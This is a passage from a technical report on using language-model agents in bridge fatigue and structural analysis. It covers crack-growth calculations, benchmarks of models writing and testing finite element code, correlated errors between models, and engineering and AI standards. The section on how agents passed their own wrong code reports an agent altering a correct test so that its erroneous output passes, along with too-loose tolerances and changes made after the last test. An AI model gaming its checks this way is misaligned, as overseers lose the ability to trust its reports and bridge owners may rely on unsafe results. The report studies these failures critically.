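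**Category.** Whoever compares the weld with the code's drawings should measure the plate, because the drawings for 50 mm and 120 mm plates look much alike. Even a correct match may not be enough. In BSI's *BS EN 1993-1-9:2025* (2025), the British committees call the stated weld quality requirements inadequate for some of the higher categories in safe-life design, which relies on the weld lasting without regular inspection for cracks. An engineer who uses one of those categories for an old bridge needs some evidence of the welds' quality.

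The stress has to match the category too. Most categories are used with the nominal stress, which leaves out the local concentration at the weld. The hot spot stress includes the concentration caused by the shape of the joint, and Nussbaumer, in *European standard for fatigue design*, explains that it has its own S–N curves. If an agent reads a stress right next to the weld from a fine mesh and combines it with a nominal category, it counts the concentration twice. With a concentration factor of 1.4, the calculated life is 2.7 times too short. Using the nominal stress with a hot spot curve makes the life too long by the same factor.

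Some welds don't fit any simple drawing. TNO (2025) studied welds at plate ends and corners, which are common in steel bridges and have complicated stresses. Engineers can assess them with either of two hot spot methods or a third based on the stress in the notch. If an agent chooses the method, someone should ask for the fatigue life calculated by at least one other.

It isn't always obvious which weld will crack first. *Predicting weld fatigue failure*, by the engineering firm Thornton Tomasetti, gives the example of an excavator's arm and boom, where complex shapes and constantly changing loads stress the welds from several directions at once. Bridge joints can be just as complicated, and an agent that checks only one weld in a joint could miss the one that will crack first.

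Weigh-in-motion data give the number and weights of the trucks, and strain gauges show what stress a truck of known weight causes. Together they test most of the steps in calculating the stress at a weld from the traffic. Nussbaumer points out that, for some types of structure, the Eurocode's fatigue loads already allow for bouncing vehicles. If an agent adds another 20% to those loads, the calculated life falls by 42%.

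**Counting.** A second cycle count should use different software and start from the unfiltered record. It also needs to use rainflow, since a simpler method can find less damage in the same record. Both programs should first pass a test with a known answer, such as the two-axle truck above. If they agree on the raw data but the agent's filtered data give less damage, an engineer has to decide whether the filter removed noise or real stress cycles from trucks.

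**Small cycles.** If some trucks exceed the fatigue limit, the smaller cycles also do damage. With the 400,000 lighter trucks in the table, the Eurocode's slopes of 3 and 5 give a fatigue life of 31 years, while a slope of 3 throughout gives 22. *Uncertainty Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* (2026) uses another common method, the Haibach extension, which continues the curve below the limit with a flatter slope, also 5 for m = 3. If a report gives only a damage sum, readers can't tell which rule the software applied.

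An agent could also leave out corrections. For example, *FLOAT* (2026) uses a formula for wind turbine towers that lowers the fatigue strength of plates thicker than a reference value.

### Crack growth as a second calculation

An S–N curve treats the weld as either intact or failed. A crack-growth calculation instead follows a crack of depth a from cycle to cycle with the Paris law:

da/dN = C (ΔK)^m, with ΔK = G Δσ √(πa).

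C and m are material constants, and G depends on the shape of the crack and the plate. ΔK measures how strongly each cycle pulls the tip of the crack open, and it rises as the crack deepens, so the growth speeds up. For m = 3, the number of cycles from an initial depth a₀ to a final depth a₁ is

N = 2 (1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁) / (C (G Δσ)³ π^1.5).

This example assumes G = 1, a₁ = 30 mm (the flange thickness) and C = 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ for lengths in millimetres, a common value for steel in air. At 60 MPa and 100,000 cycles a year, a crack 1 mm deep takes 26 years to grow through the flange, and one 0.5 mm deep takes 39 years. Including the extra stress at the weld would shorten both times.

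The calculated fatigue life depends heavily on the initial crack depth, which nobody can measure on an ordinary weld. It also depends on G. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) sets G to 1 for simplicity, but a shallow crack along the edge of a plate has a G of about 1.12 and grows 40% faster than it would if G were 1.

A crack-growth result that agrees with the S–N result may prove little, because the crack-growth parameters can be adjusted to make them agree. *Sequential Bayesian diagnosis and prognosis of structural deterioration from measured structural responses* (2026) adjusts some of these parameters until both methods give consistent fatigue reliabilities for 22 welded connections. This is a sensible way to set up a model that later inspections will update, but the agreement can't serve as a check. To use crack growth as a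 check, the engineer has to fix the constants from a published source, such as the British flaw-assessment guide BS 7910, before comparing the results. Both methods also use the same stress range, Δσ, so only a measurement can show that it is wrong.

### Tests of language models on fatigue

Few studies have tested language models on fatigue, and none seems to have checked whether a model can choose the detail category of a real bridge weld and calculate its fatigue life correctly.

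SHM-Agents, the Harbin system, comes closest. In one dialogue, a user asks for the fatigue damage from half an hour of traffic. The system generates the vehicles from its traffic model, and a fatigue algorithm already trained for the bridge estimates the damage. The system answers with two short sentences and a diagram, but doesn't give a detail category, an S–N curve or a counting method. Bao and colleagues don't compare the damage with a second calculation or with measured strains.

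Half an hour is also too short to estimate a fatigue life. At 100,000 heavy trucks a year, about six cross in that time, give or take two or three. Scaling up the damage from one random half hour to a year would typically give an error of about 40% from chance alone. Luo and colleagues list no fatigue calculation among the main tools of BOMMA, the other Harbin system.

*Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on which parts of the work current models do well. It tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 200 tasks, mostly about aluminium and high-entropy alloys. The models scored 92–99% when the question supplied all the inputs for a calculation, but only 23–31% when they had to predict a number for a material in a particular condition.

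In one problem, on fatigue, Claude Fable 5.1 first estimated a life of 150,000 cycles at 450 MPa, then searched the literature and changed this to 100,000, close to the reference value of 106,000. At 200 MPa it kept its estimate of 3 million cycles, although the reference value was 740,000. The second error would worry a bridge engineer more, because welds in bridges work at low stresses for millions of cycles. However, the engineer would take the S–N curve from a design code, so the model would not have to guess it. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that a current model can be trusted much more to calculate Miner's sum than to supply its inputs.

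Models can also recall fatigue theory. In *From Data to Theory* (Alfred and Sundararaghavan, 2026), agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 produced the Paris law without looking it up and fitted it to published crack data. The paper warns that an agent can return a wrong or incomplete equation even when the fit looks strong. This matters for fatigue because tests rarely last as long as a bridge, so an equation that fits the test data may still be wrong at the stresses the bridge carries in service.

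### When the calculation and the inspection disagree

Suppose the bridge is 60 years old, 13 years past its calculated life of 47 years, and inspectors have found no crack. This is not surprising, because the Eurocode sets its curves so that about 95% of welds last longer than calculated. If the logarithm (base 10) of the life has a standard deviation of 0.2, which is typical for welds, the median life is about 100 years and the chance that this weld has already failed is about 13%.

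A clean inspection lowers that chance, but not to zero. In the test described earlier, inspectors found 65% of the cracks on average. At that rate, the 13% falls to about 5%. (A crack big enough to count as failure would be easier to find, so the true figure is probably lower.)

An inspection that finds no cracks is stronger evidence when it covers many welds. If the bridge has 40 such welds with the same stress range, the calculation implies that about five should have failed by now. An inspection would have only about a 3% chance of missing all five, so if it finds none, the calculation is probably too pessimistic. Measured stresses are often lower than calculated ones because the deck and parapets help to carry the load. The owner should therefore have the strains measured before paying to strengthen the girders. If the stress range turns out to be 48 MPa, the calculated life rises to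 at least 140 years.

A crack in a weld with a long calculated life is more urgent. The formula has no input for a crack, so an agent with only S–N tools would still report 47 years. The weld may have had a large flaw from the start, or someone may have chosen the wrong category. The model may also leave out the movement that caused the crack, such as a cross-brace pushing the web sideways, a common source of cracks in steel bridges.

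The engineer should work from the measured crack instead of the calculated life. By the formula above, a crack 5 mm deep would grow through the flange in about eight years, or sooner because of the weld. Inspecting every two years would allow at most three or four more measurements before then, and the first would show whether the crack is growing faster than predicted. Whatever the owner decides about this crack, inspectors should check the same weld on the other girders straight away, because the mistake in the calculation probably applies to them too.

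## Can a second language model do the checking?

Most of the checks described so far need an engineer to go back to the drawings, choose a test or work something out by hand. A second language model could attempt much of this in minutes for about a dollar, so owners and consultants will be tempted to use one. Its check is independent only if it does not rely on the assumptions, model, code or people behind the first result. Like a second structural model, it has to start from the original documents. Even then, it may make the same mistake as the first language model, and the agreement between them would hide this shared error.

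### Writing code and testing it are different skills

The best evidence on structural calculations comes from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, which Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune published in November 2026. They gave 15 language models 17 finite element tasks, such as writing a function that calculates how a three-dimensional elastic body moves under a sudden load. Each model tried each task five times, without being able to run its code. An attempt counted as correct only if its results matched a reference solution on every preset input. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most attempts right (87.1%) and DeepSeek V4 Flash got the fewest (32.9%).

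The models also wrote tests for the same functions. A test was effective if the reference solution passed it and every faulty version the researchers had prepared failed it. GPT-6 Astra had the highest share of effective tests, at 82.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at writing the functions, but only 49.9% of its tests were effective.

The gap is even wider on single tasks. Given some ready-made helper functions, Fable wrote a correct solver for thin-plate bending in all five attempts, but none of its tests for that solver were effective. Astra never wrote correct shape functions for the Specht triangle, an element used for such plates, but all its tests for them were effective. A model can sometimes check work it can't do, probably because a test can rely on a simple property of the right answer without requiring the full answer. An owner choosing a language model as a checker should therefore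 consider how well it finds errors, not how well it builds structural models.

These scores are rising fast. In *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with easier tasks, the best tester was GPT-5, which scored 73.8%.

### Right once in three attempts, or right every time

Hamdi and colleagues report two measures of success over three attempts. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of the three is correct, and Pass³ is the chance that all three are. If a model gets a task right c times out of five, then

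Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3)/C(5, 3) and Pass³ = C(c, 3)/C(5, 3),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that succeeds in three attempts out of five has a Pass@3 of 100% but a Pass³ of only 10%.

Claude Opus 5, working as an agent that could run and revise its code, reached a Pass@3 of 96.5% and a Pass³ of 77.1%. It solved 13 of the 17 tasks every time and the other four between one and three times out of five. The Pass@3 figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three answers is correct. An engineer who runs the analysis once should expect a success rate of 85.9%, the average over all attempts.

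Running the same model again is a weak check because it tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. If Opus 5's failures had been spread at random over the tasks, all three attempts at a task would have failed about 0.3% of the time, but the actual figure was 3.5%. Reruns are still an easy way to find unreliable results, since five attempts at each of the four difficult tasks gave both right and wrong answers.

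When reruns agree, the answer may still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is outdated, and a current model would get many more of these questions right. But a model can be more consistent without being more accurate, as GPT-4.1 was compared with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

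### How agents passed their own wrong code

Six of the models also worked as agents that could run their code, write their own tests and make corrections before submitting. They submitted code in 926 runs, and 249 of these submissions (27%) were wrong, although the agent had done some checking in every case. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the weaknesses in this checking into six types. The last column of the table shows what each type could look like for the 20-metre girder.

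| Weakness | Share of the 249 | Example from the study | On the girder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a cube aligned with the axes, and the solver failed on a distorted mesh | Testing only an uncorroded girder |
| Reliance on generic checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took a symmetric stiffness matrix and correct rigid-body movement as proof that its solver was right | Accepting the model because the reactions equal the loads |
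| Error shared by test and code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in both its code and its expected results | Leaving the new asphalt out of both the model and the hand calculation |
| Test altered to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output | Changing the formula from wL²/8 to wL²/24 to match the model with fixed ends |
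| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna submitted an untested revision that gave negative accumulated plastic strain | Changing a support after the check |
| Tolerance too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so a result of zero would pass | Accepting any deflection within 25 mm of the expected 20 mm |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because one submission can have several weaknesses.)

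The cube shows how a test can miss the cases that matter. Skewed elements were one of the problems in the Sleipner model, and a cube has none, so adding more tests on cubes would not have helped.

The percentages are less certain than they look, because language models assigned the categories. Three models labelled each case, and a fourth settled the 145 cases on which they disagreed. The researchers had developed the categories by reading more than 20 cases themselves. The count of 249 wrong submissions is more certain, because it comes from comparing numbers with the reference solutions.

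Altered tests are the most worrying type of agent failure for a bridge owner. The agent, Kimi K3, had a correct test that showed the error, but altered it so that the error no longer appeared. It could not have done this if another agent or a person had controlled the test.

### Separating the coder from the tester

Hamdi and colleagues then used one agent to write the code and another to test it. Both receive the task description, but they keep separate conversation histories. The tester can run the coder's program but can't read its source code. It keeps its tests from one version to the next and sends back written comments with the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves. Only the tester can submit the final version.

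With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass³ was 88.8%, the highest scores in the study. The 85 runs cost $65.72 in total, or 77 cents each. With the roles reversed, the scores were 91.8% and 84.7%.

One run shows what the tester adds. Fable wrote a solver for a rubber-like material and checked it against an exact solution. The two agreed to about 11 decimal places. Astra then tried other loads and meshes and found failures, and Fable corrected one formula in response. Next, Astra moved every point on the model's boundary sideways by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved by that amount too, but one did not, and Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. The third version of the solver passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the benchmark's own evaluation.

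Hamdi and colleagues call this arrangement exploratory, with good reason. They designed it after studying the agents' failures on the same 17 tasks and tried only one pair of models. They also did not test Astra or Fable as single agents that could run code, so nobody knows how much of the improvement comes from the tester. Code execution alone had raised Claude Opus 5's Pass³ from 65.9% to 77.1%. They want future studies to compare coder-tester pairs with single agents that have the same computing budget.

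Even in the better pairing, the tester approved six wrong programs out of 85. Four were versions of the Specht shape functions, and the other two were plate solvers that use the same element. Fable's tests for those shape functions had all been effective against the researchers' prepared faults, but they missed the errors Astra made. A checker that does well on prepared faults may therefore still miss real ones.

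The evidence is better for hiding the source code from the tester. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five mostly small language models and had the same models write tests for them. Tests written from the task description alone found 25% of the faults, while tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code found only 14%. Once a model had seen the code, it made little use of the description. Asking it to question its own tests produced more tests, but they still found fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. In one example of how this happens, from *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a model mistook a program's faulty behaviour for intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it.

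Both percentages are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately kept faults that are hard to find. The practical lesson for a bridge is to give the checking model the drawings, the inspection report and the maintenance log, and to withhold the first model's input file and explanation until the checking model has produced its own values.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

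Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 structural analyses contain a serious error, and that each checker misses a share q = 20% of such errors. If two checkers miss errors independently, both miss a given error with probability q², or 4%. If their misses have a correlation ρ, the probability is

q² + ρq(1 − q).

| Checkers | Chance that an error gets through | Wrong analyses that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20 |
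| Two, independent | 4% | 4 |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.39 | 10.2% | about 10 |
| Two that always miss the same errors | 20% | 20 |

At a correlation of 0.39, the second checker still halves the number of wrong analyses that pass, leaving ten. An engineer who assumed independence would expect only four.

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. With k judges, the number of independent votes is roughly k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is 0.39, which gives 2.2 for the nine models. Adding more similar models can never raise the number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct answer in this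 test was whatever most of 100 people chose, and people often disagreed too, so some of the "errors" may be matters of interpretation, though there is less room for interpretation in a bending moment.

Programming is closer to structural analysis, and two studies from 2026 found the same pattern there. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 programs from one specification and ran them on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, where 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The specification called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but the most common fault was to calculate the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. This fault appeared in programs written by different companies' agents and in different programming languages. The study repeated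 a 1986 experiment in which programs written by people also shared many faults.

Redundancy still helped. When three programs voted, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain it would have brought if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of that gain. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as values at the limit of the permitted range. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt called for an unconventional solution. Telling a model to act as a sceptical reviewer therefore probably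 doesn't make it independent of the model that did the work.

Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a later test on legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on that test, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

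It may be possible to choose pairs of models that share fewer errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much texts from 38 models differ by testing how well a program could compress them together. They also compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. After correcting for chance, shared errors were about half as common among the most different pairs as among the most similar ones, but still more common than chance. Nobody seems to have used this method to choose a checker in engineering.

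None of these studies measured shared errors in structural models of real bridges. Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often language models share errors, because they offer only a few wrong answers. Two language models that make unrelated slips in a structural calculation will rarely arrive at the same wrong number, so agreement between them rules out most such slips. But if both wrongly assume that the girder's ends are fixed, both will report 167 kN·m instead of 500, so their agreement doesn't show that the supports were modeled correctly.

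### The Institution of Structural Engineers' position

The Institution of Structural Engineers says language models "cannot currently be relied upon as independent checkers" because they lack the experience, judgement and understanding of context to recognise subtle but serious errors. It takes this position in the companion page on language models to *Calculation models* (2026), a guide to software for engineering calculations that it announced in July 2026. Design engineers may use language models on their own work to check grammar and formatting or to spot omissions and inconsistencies. Once the work goes out for review, a competent, professionally licensed engineer has to check it and accept responsibility.

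IStructE adds a rule for Categories 2 and 3, the more independent levels of checking in the British standard for roads and bridges. The designer must record which language model the design team used, and the checker should not use that model or any tool built on it. Many firms' in-house tools run on a commercial model under another name, so two firms could easily use the same model without knowing it.

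The evidence supports the rule, since programs from a single model gained the least from voting, but the rule should probably be stricter. It isn't clear whether two versions from the same developer count as the same underlying model. In Kim and colleagues' data, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, so it would be sensible to treat a developer's related models as one. Using different models is also only a minimum, since Astra and Fable come from different companies and still let six wrong programs through.

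IStructE's doubts about calculation are less well supported. It considers language models incapable of reliable calculation and advises engineers to tell them not to perform any. To support this, it reproduces a GPT-4 answer from June 2025 that lists the model's weaknesses, including arithmetic mistakes and invented formulas. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a model's description of itself is weak evidence. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.1% on hard finite element tasks without running any code. Progress has been uneven, though, and Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 had only a limited ability to write correct scripts for analysing frames.

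Better arithmetic does little to weaken the case against using language models as independent checkers. The main concern is that models make errors of judgement, such as assuming the wrong support or leaving out a load, and that different models tend to make the same errors. IStructE's conclusion therefore still holds, although the page should cite better evidence than the GPT-4 answer.

### Tasks a second model can take

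A second model is useful for checks in which it gets the original documents and an engineer or ordinary code can confirm what it finds:

- It can read the critical values again from the inspection report, without seeing the first model's values. Conventional code then lists the differences. This would probably catch the 0.45 inches that became 0.45 mm.
- It can write tests from the engineer's description of the bridge, including unusual cases. Conventional code runs them, and the first model can neither see nor change them.
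- It can look for omissions, for example by comparing the list of loads with the maintenance log. This could reveal the missing asphalt.
- It can compare the final report with the log of what the software actually ran. In the SHM-Agents example, it might have noticed that nobody had updated the finite element model.

The engineer should do the hand calculation and check the supports even if the second model flags no problem. If it does flag one, someone can usually settle the matter within minutes by looking at the drawing or the log. Too many false alarms would waste time, though, and people would learn to ignore the model. Hamdi and colleagues' study doesn't show how common they would be, because its test scores combine false alarms with missed errors.

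Before relying on a checking model, a firm can try it on old analyses with known errors. If the model finds all 30 errors in a test of 30, the firm can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 10% of errors of that kind. The test should use the firm's own past errors rather than planted ones, because Fable's tests caught every planted fault in the Specht functions and then missed Astra's real ones.

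The second model should not decide that a difference between two results is harmless, or choose which results the engineer looks at, because both kinds of decision went wrong on Sleipner A.

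## Which standards for engineering software apply, and where do they fall short?

A bridge owner who pays for an analysis can't repeat every check on it. Many industries instead rely on standards that set out what evidence those who did the work should be able to show. None of the standards discussed here covers a language-model-driven bridge analysis from start to finish. Some cover structural models, and others cover software tools, AI systems or the organisations that use them. Most are voluntary, so they bind a firm only if a law, regulator or contract requires them.

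### Standards for simulation models

The closest fit is the *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2020), from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Its designation is V&V 10-2019, but ASME now calls it VVUQ 10 (UQ stands for uncertainty quantification). A reaffirmed edition, 2019 (R2025), replaced it in January 2026. Reaffirmation normally leaves a standard's technical content unchanged, so the text predates ChatGPT.

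The standard covers how to develop a model, verify the code and the individual calculation, validate the model against experiments, and deal with uncertainty (ASME, 2026). For the 20-metre girder, the evidence would be benchmark results for the solver, a mesh study, a comparison with a load test and a statement of how far off the result might be. The standard applies directly to a finite element model of a bridge, although ASME's list of main industries does not include civil engineering. It gives general guidance, so the engineer still has to decide how closely the model must match the load test.

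Among ASME's companion documents, *The Role of Uncertainty Quantification in Verification and Validation* (2022) covers uncertainty in more detail, and ASME scheduled its next edition for 2026. VVUQ 50.1 covers a model's life cycle, from requirements to retirement. VVUQ 60.1 is a questionnaire for choosing simulation software. It would help a firm choose between Ansys and OpenSeesPy, but it excludes software that does not simulate anything, including the language model that runs them.

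NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) is stricter. It has 43 mandatory requirements and grades evidence from level 0 (insufficient) to level 4, according to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a summary by the software company Validas. Level 4 for validation requires all the model's outputs to compare well with data from the real system over its full operation. A bridge model can hardly reach that level, because nobody loads a working bridge to failure.

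The requirements are binding for NASA's own work and apply to bridges only by analogy. One rule worth copying is that each NASA programme sets its acceptance criteria and NASA's Technical Authority must approve them. A bridge owner could approve these criteria before the analysis starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. NASA's handbook for the standard (NASA, 2026) gives guidance but adds no requirements.

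DNV is a Norwegian assurance company that works mainly in shipping and energy. Its *Assurance of simulation models* (DNV-RP-0513, 2021) bases the required confidence level on the risk of the application. In DNV's slides, this level depends on the risk "that the model is fooling the user", which describes a silent error well. DNV then assesses both the model's supplier and the model itself. It assesses the conceptual model before anyone verifies the software version. For the girder, somebody would decide at the conceptual stage whether the ends turn freely.

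If a language model builds the structural model, the supplier in this sense is presumably the firm that runs it, since OpenAI or Anthropic will not know about the bridge. DNV also recommends reusing component models that have already passed these checks. This would suit language models well, because an owner could keep a library of checked girder models and the language model would only choose one and fill in the dimensions, with far fewer chances to define a support incorrectly.

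NAFEMS, the simulation association that reworked the Sleipner calculation, publishes benchmark problems with known answers for testing solvers, and guidelines on how firms should manage the quality of their simulation work. Both are voluntary and apply directly to bridges.

### The tool classes of IEC 61508-3

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. Part 3 covers their software and the tools used to write it. Tool qualification means showing, with documented evidence, that a tool is fit for that use. The standard is not harmonised under any EU directive, according to the technology consultancy Gofore (2025), but many companies use it.

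*IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a presentation for the safety company UL Solutions, explains the three classes of tools in the standard's 2010 edition. The last column applies them by analogy to a bridge analysis.

| Class | What the tool can do | Example in the standard | Bridge analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cannot affect the safety software | Text editor | Language model that corrects the report's grammar |
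| T2 | Can miss an error but not create one | Test coverage tool | Second language model as a checker |
| T3 | Can put an error into the product | Compiler | Solver, or language model that writes its input file |

For a T3 tool, the developer needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. A developer can test a solver against its manual, which states the equations it solves, but a language model's documentation doesn't state what input file the model should write for a given bridge.

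The standard applies to bridge analysis only by analogy, because it covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems. (It might apply directly if a system like BOMMA closed a bridge by switching the traffic signals itself.) Read literally, its tool classes would wrongly exempt a language model that analyses a bridge from qualification. EL-Sayed points out that a modelling tool that generates no code falls into T1 and needs no qualification, even if its errors affect safety. The language model would also count as T1, because it writes no code for an electronic safety system.

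The third edition takes a more useful approach. According to EL-Sayed's summary of the draft, the required confidence in a tool depends on what effects its errors could have and how well the user can detect them. For a generating tool with the highest safety impact, the required level is 4 if nobody checks for its errors, 3 if checks on data derived from the output would find them, and 1 if checks on the direct output would. Comparing an extracted corrosion depth with the inspector's words checks the direct output, while calculating the moment by hand checks data derived from it.

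At level 4, the draft strongly recommends evidence of how developers designed the tool and tested its modules. No such evidence exists for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training. At level 1, the draft strongly recommends only a usage plan, a classification and user documentation, which a firm could provide for a language model.

The vote on the third edition of IEC's functional safety standard closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still listed it as in development. The draft sent out for comment, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has no requirements on AI beyond references to outside guidance, so the new edition won't settle much about AI.

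### Standards for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning a firm's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and audits for AI. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, classifies it as an organisation-level standard. An engineering firm can use it directly, but a certificate would show only that the firm has procedures for its language models, not that anyone modelled the girder's supports correctly.

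DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023) covers the system that contains the AI. It describes how to learn enough about the system's behaviour to justify confidence in it. In a follow-up paper (2026), DNV recommends structured arguments that link each safety claim to evidence. DNV also warns that a one-time assessment is not enough, because AI does not behave like a fixed, predictable component.

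Other ISO/IEC work connects AI with functional safety, the field of IEC 61508. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, 2024) covers AI that helps to design or develop safety functions. The bridge case is similar, because the language model is used in the office and is not part of the structure. The technical report is only informative, and the requirements are planned for a technical specification, TS 22440. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, the first part of TS 22440 will be used alongside existing safety standards. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC's comment period closed in April 2026.

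Even new AI standards may not cover language models. For example, ISO's (2026) risk management guidance for medical devices that use machine learning excludes devices with large language models or generative AI.

| Document | What it covers | Use for a bridge assessment |
|---|---|---|
| ASME V&V 10 | Solver and structural model | Direct |
| NASA-STD-7009B | Models, simulations and their results | By analogy |
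| NAFEMS guidance | Solver and organisation | Direct |
| DNV-RP-0513 | Structural model and its supplier | Direct, though written with other industries in mind |
| IEC 61508-3 | Software tools | By analogy |
| DNV-RP-0671 | System that contains the AI | Direct, but not specific to structures |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Direct |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and electronic safety functions | By analogy |

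### Assumptions that a language model breaks

Conventional tool qualification works because of certain properties of solvers and compilers. Language models lack most of these properties, though a firm can restore some of them in how it sets up the system.

| Assumption | Solver | Language model | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated specification | The manual gives the equations | No document defines the right output | Specify the output, such as a table with units and page numbers |
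| Fixed version | The firm keeps the installed version | The provider can change or withdraw it | Use a dated version or downloadable weights |
| Repeatable output | The same input gives the same result | The same instruction can give different results | Save the output and check that |
| Bounded input range | The manual states the limits | It accepts any text | Let ordinary code reject bridges outside a tested range |
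| Known failure modes | Users know, for example, that skewed elements can distort shear | The next version may fail in new ways | Test again and keep a list of past errors |

Claude Opus 5 had mixed results on repeated finite element tasks, which shows that repeatability is a practical problem. Saving the input file that the language model writes solves part of it, because the saved file stays the same, as an engineer's would. The firm can then assess that file by ASME's standard without knowing what the model would write next time.

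A firm that qualified a language model in 2024 and kept the same version for five years would, by the end, be using a much weaker model than its competitors and probably making more errors. A five-year-old version of a solver, by contrast, is often adequate.

Engineers don't meet these assumptions either, as the four very different ratings of one corroded member showed. The profession deals with this by examining engineers' competence and checking their work, so a language model needs to be treated as something between a tool and a junior colleague.

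### Parts that conventional methods can qualify

Tan proposes to make this decision separately for each unit of work. Ordinary code checks some units, and statistical tests support others. People decide where neither is possible, and an established solver keeps the work it already does well. Applied to a bridge analysis, the division might look like this:

| Part of the system | Suitable evidence | What it leaves open |
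|---|---|---|
| Solver | Benchmarks, a fixed version and stated limits | Whether the structural model fits the bridge |
| Unit and range checks | Ordinary software tests | A believable wrong value, such as 0.45 mm |
| Design code rules | Worked examples with known answers | Whether this rule and edition apply |
| Reading of inspection reports | A test on a sample of the owner's reports | Whether any one value is right |
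| Choice of supports, loads and method | An engineer's review, supported by measurements | Errors that the engineer also misses |
| Recommendation | An authorised engineer's decision | Whether that decision is right |

Conventional qualification works for the first three but not the others, because nobody can write down the right answer for every bridge in advance.

Even a perfect check covers only what someone has written into it. Tan distinguishes a check's soundness from its fidelity, which is how well the written rule captures what the engineers require. A rule without bugs can still pass the corroded girder with wrongly fixed ends from the earlier example. A rule can also omit a convention that every engineer takes for granted, such as the load level at which a limit applies. Formal approval doesn't correct these problems, so someone should derive the rule again from the design code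 without looking at the first version.

Tan tried the method on part of an aircraft wing, splitting the structural analysis into 17 units. A language model wrote the program for the geometry, which passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. The calculated stresses were favourable, but the mesh study lacked the evidence of convergence Tan had specified in advance, so the workflow referred the stress criteria to an engineer instead of passing them. An agent that only compared stresses with limits would have passed them. This was a single run of a workflow Tan designed, so it shows that the method is workable but not how often it catches errors.

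### Is checking the output enough?

Some engineers see no need to qualify the language model if somebody checks its output. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026), on models of complex engineered systems, argues that safety-critical industries already accept uncertified tools as long as qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. Tan's framework supports this for automatic checks. If a check never accepts a result that breaks the rule, no such result gets through, even if the language model is wrong nine times out of ten and wastes time. The third edition of IEC 61508-3 also lowers the required confidence in tools whose errors the user can detect.

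*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) takes a stricter view of safety-critical software. In its system, a language model writes drafts and formal tools check them. But the paper counts the checked output only as evidence towards certification, which also needs qualified tools, validated requirements, independence, version control and a review of the whole argument.

Which side of the disagreement is right depends on how many errors the checks catch. In the earlier example, the language model got 100 of 1,000 analyses wrong, and a checker that missed 20% of those errors let 20 through. If a better model got only ten wrong, two would get through. The model's reliability would stop mattering only if the checks caught every error, and they don't catch every error in supports, loads and methods.

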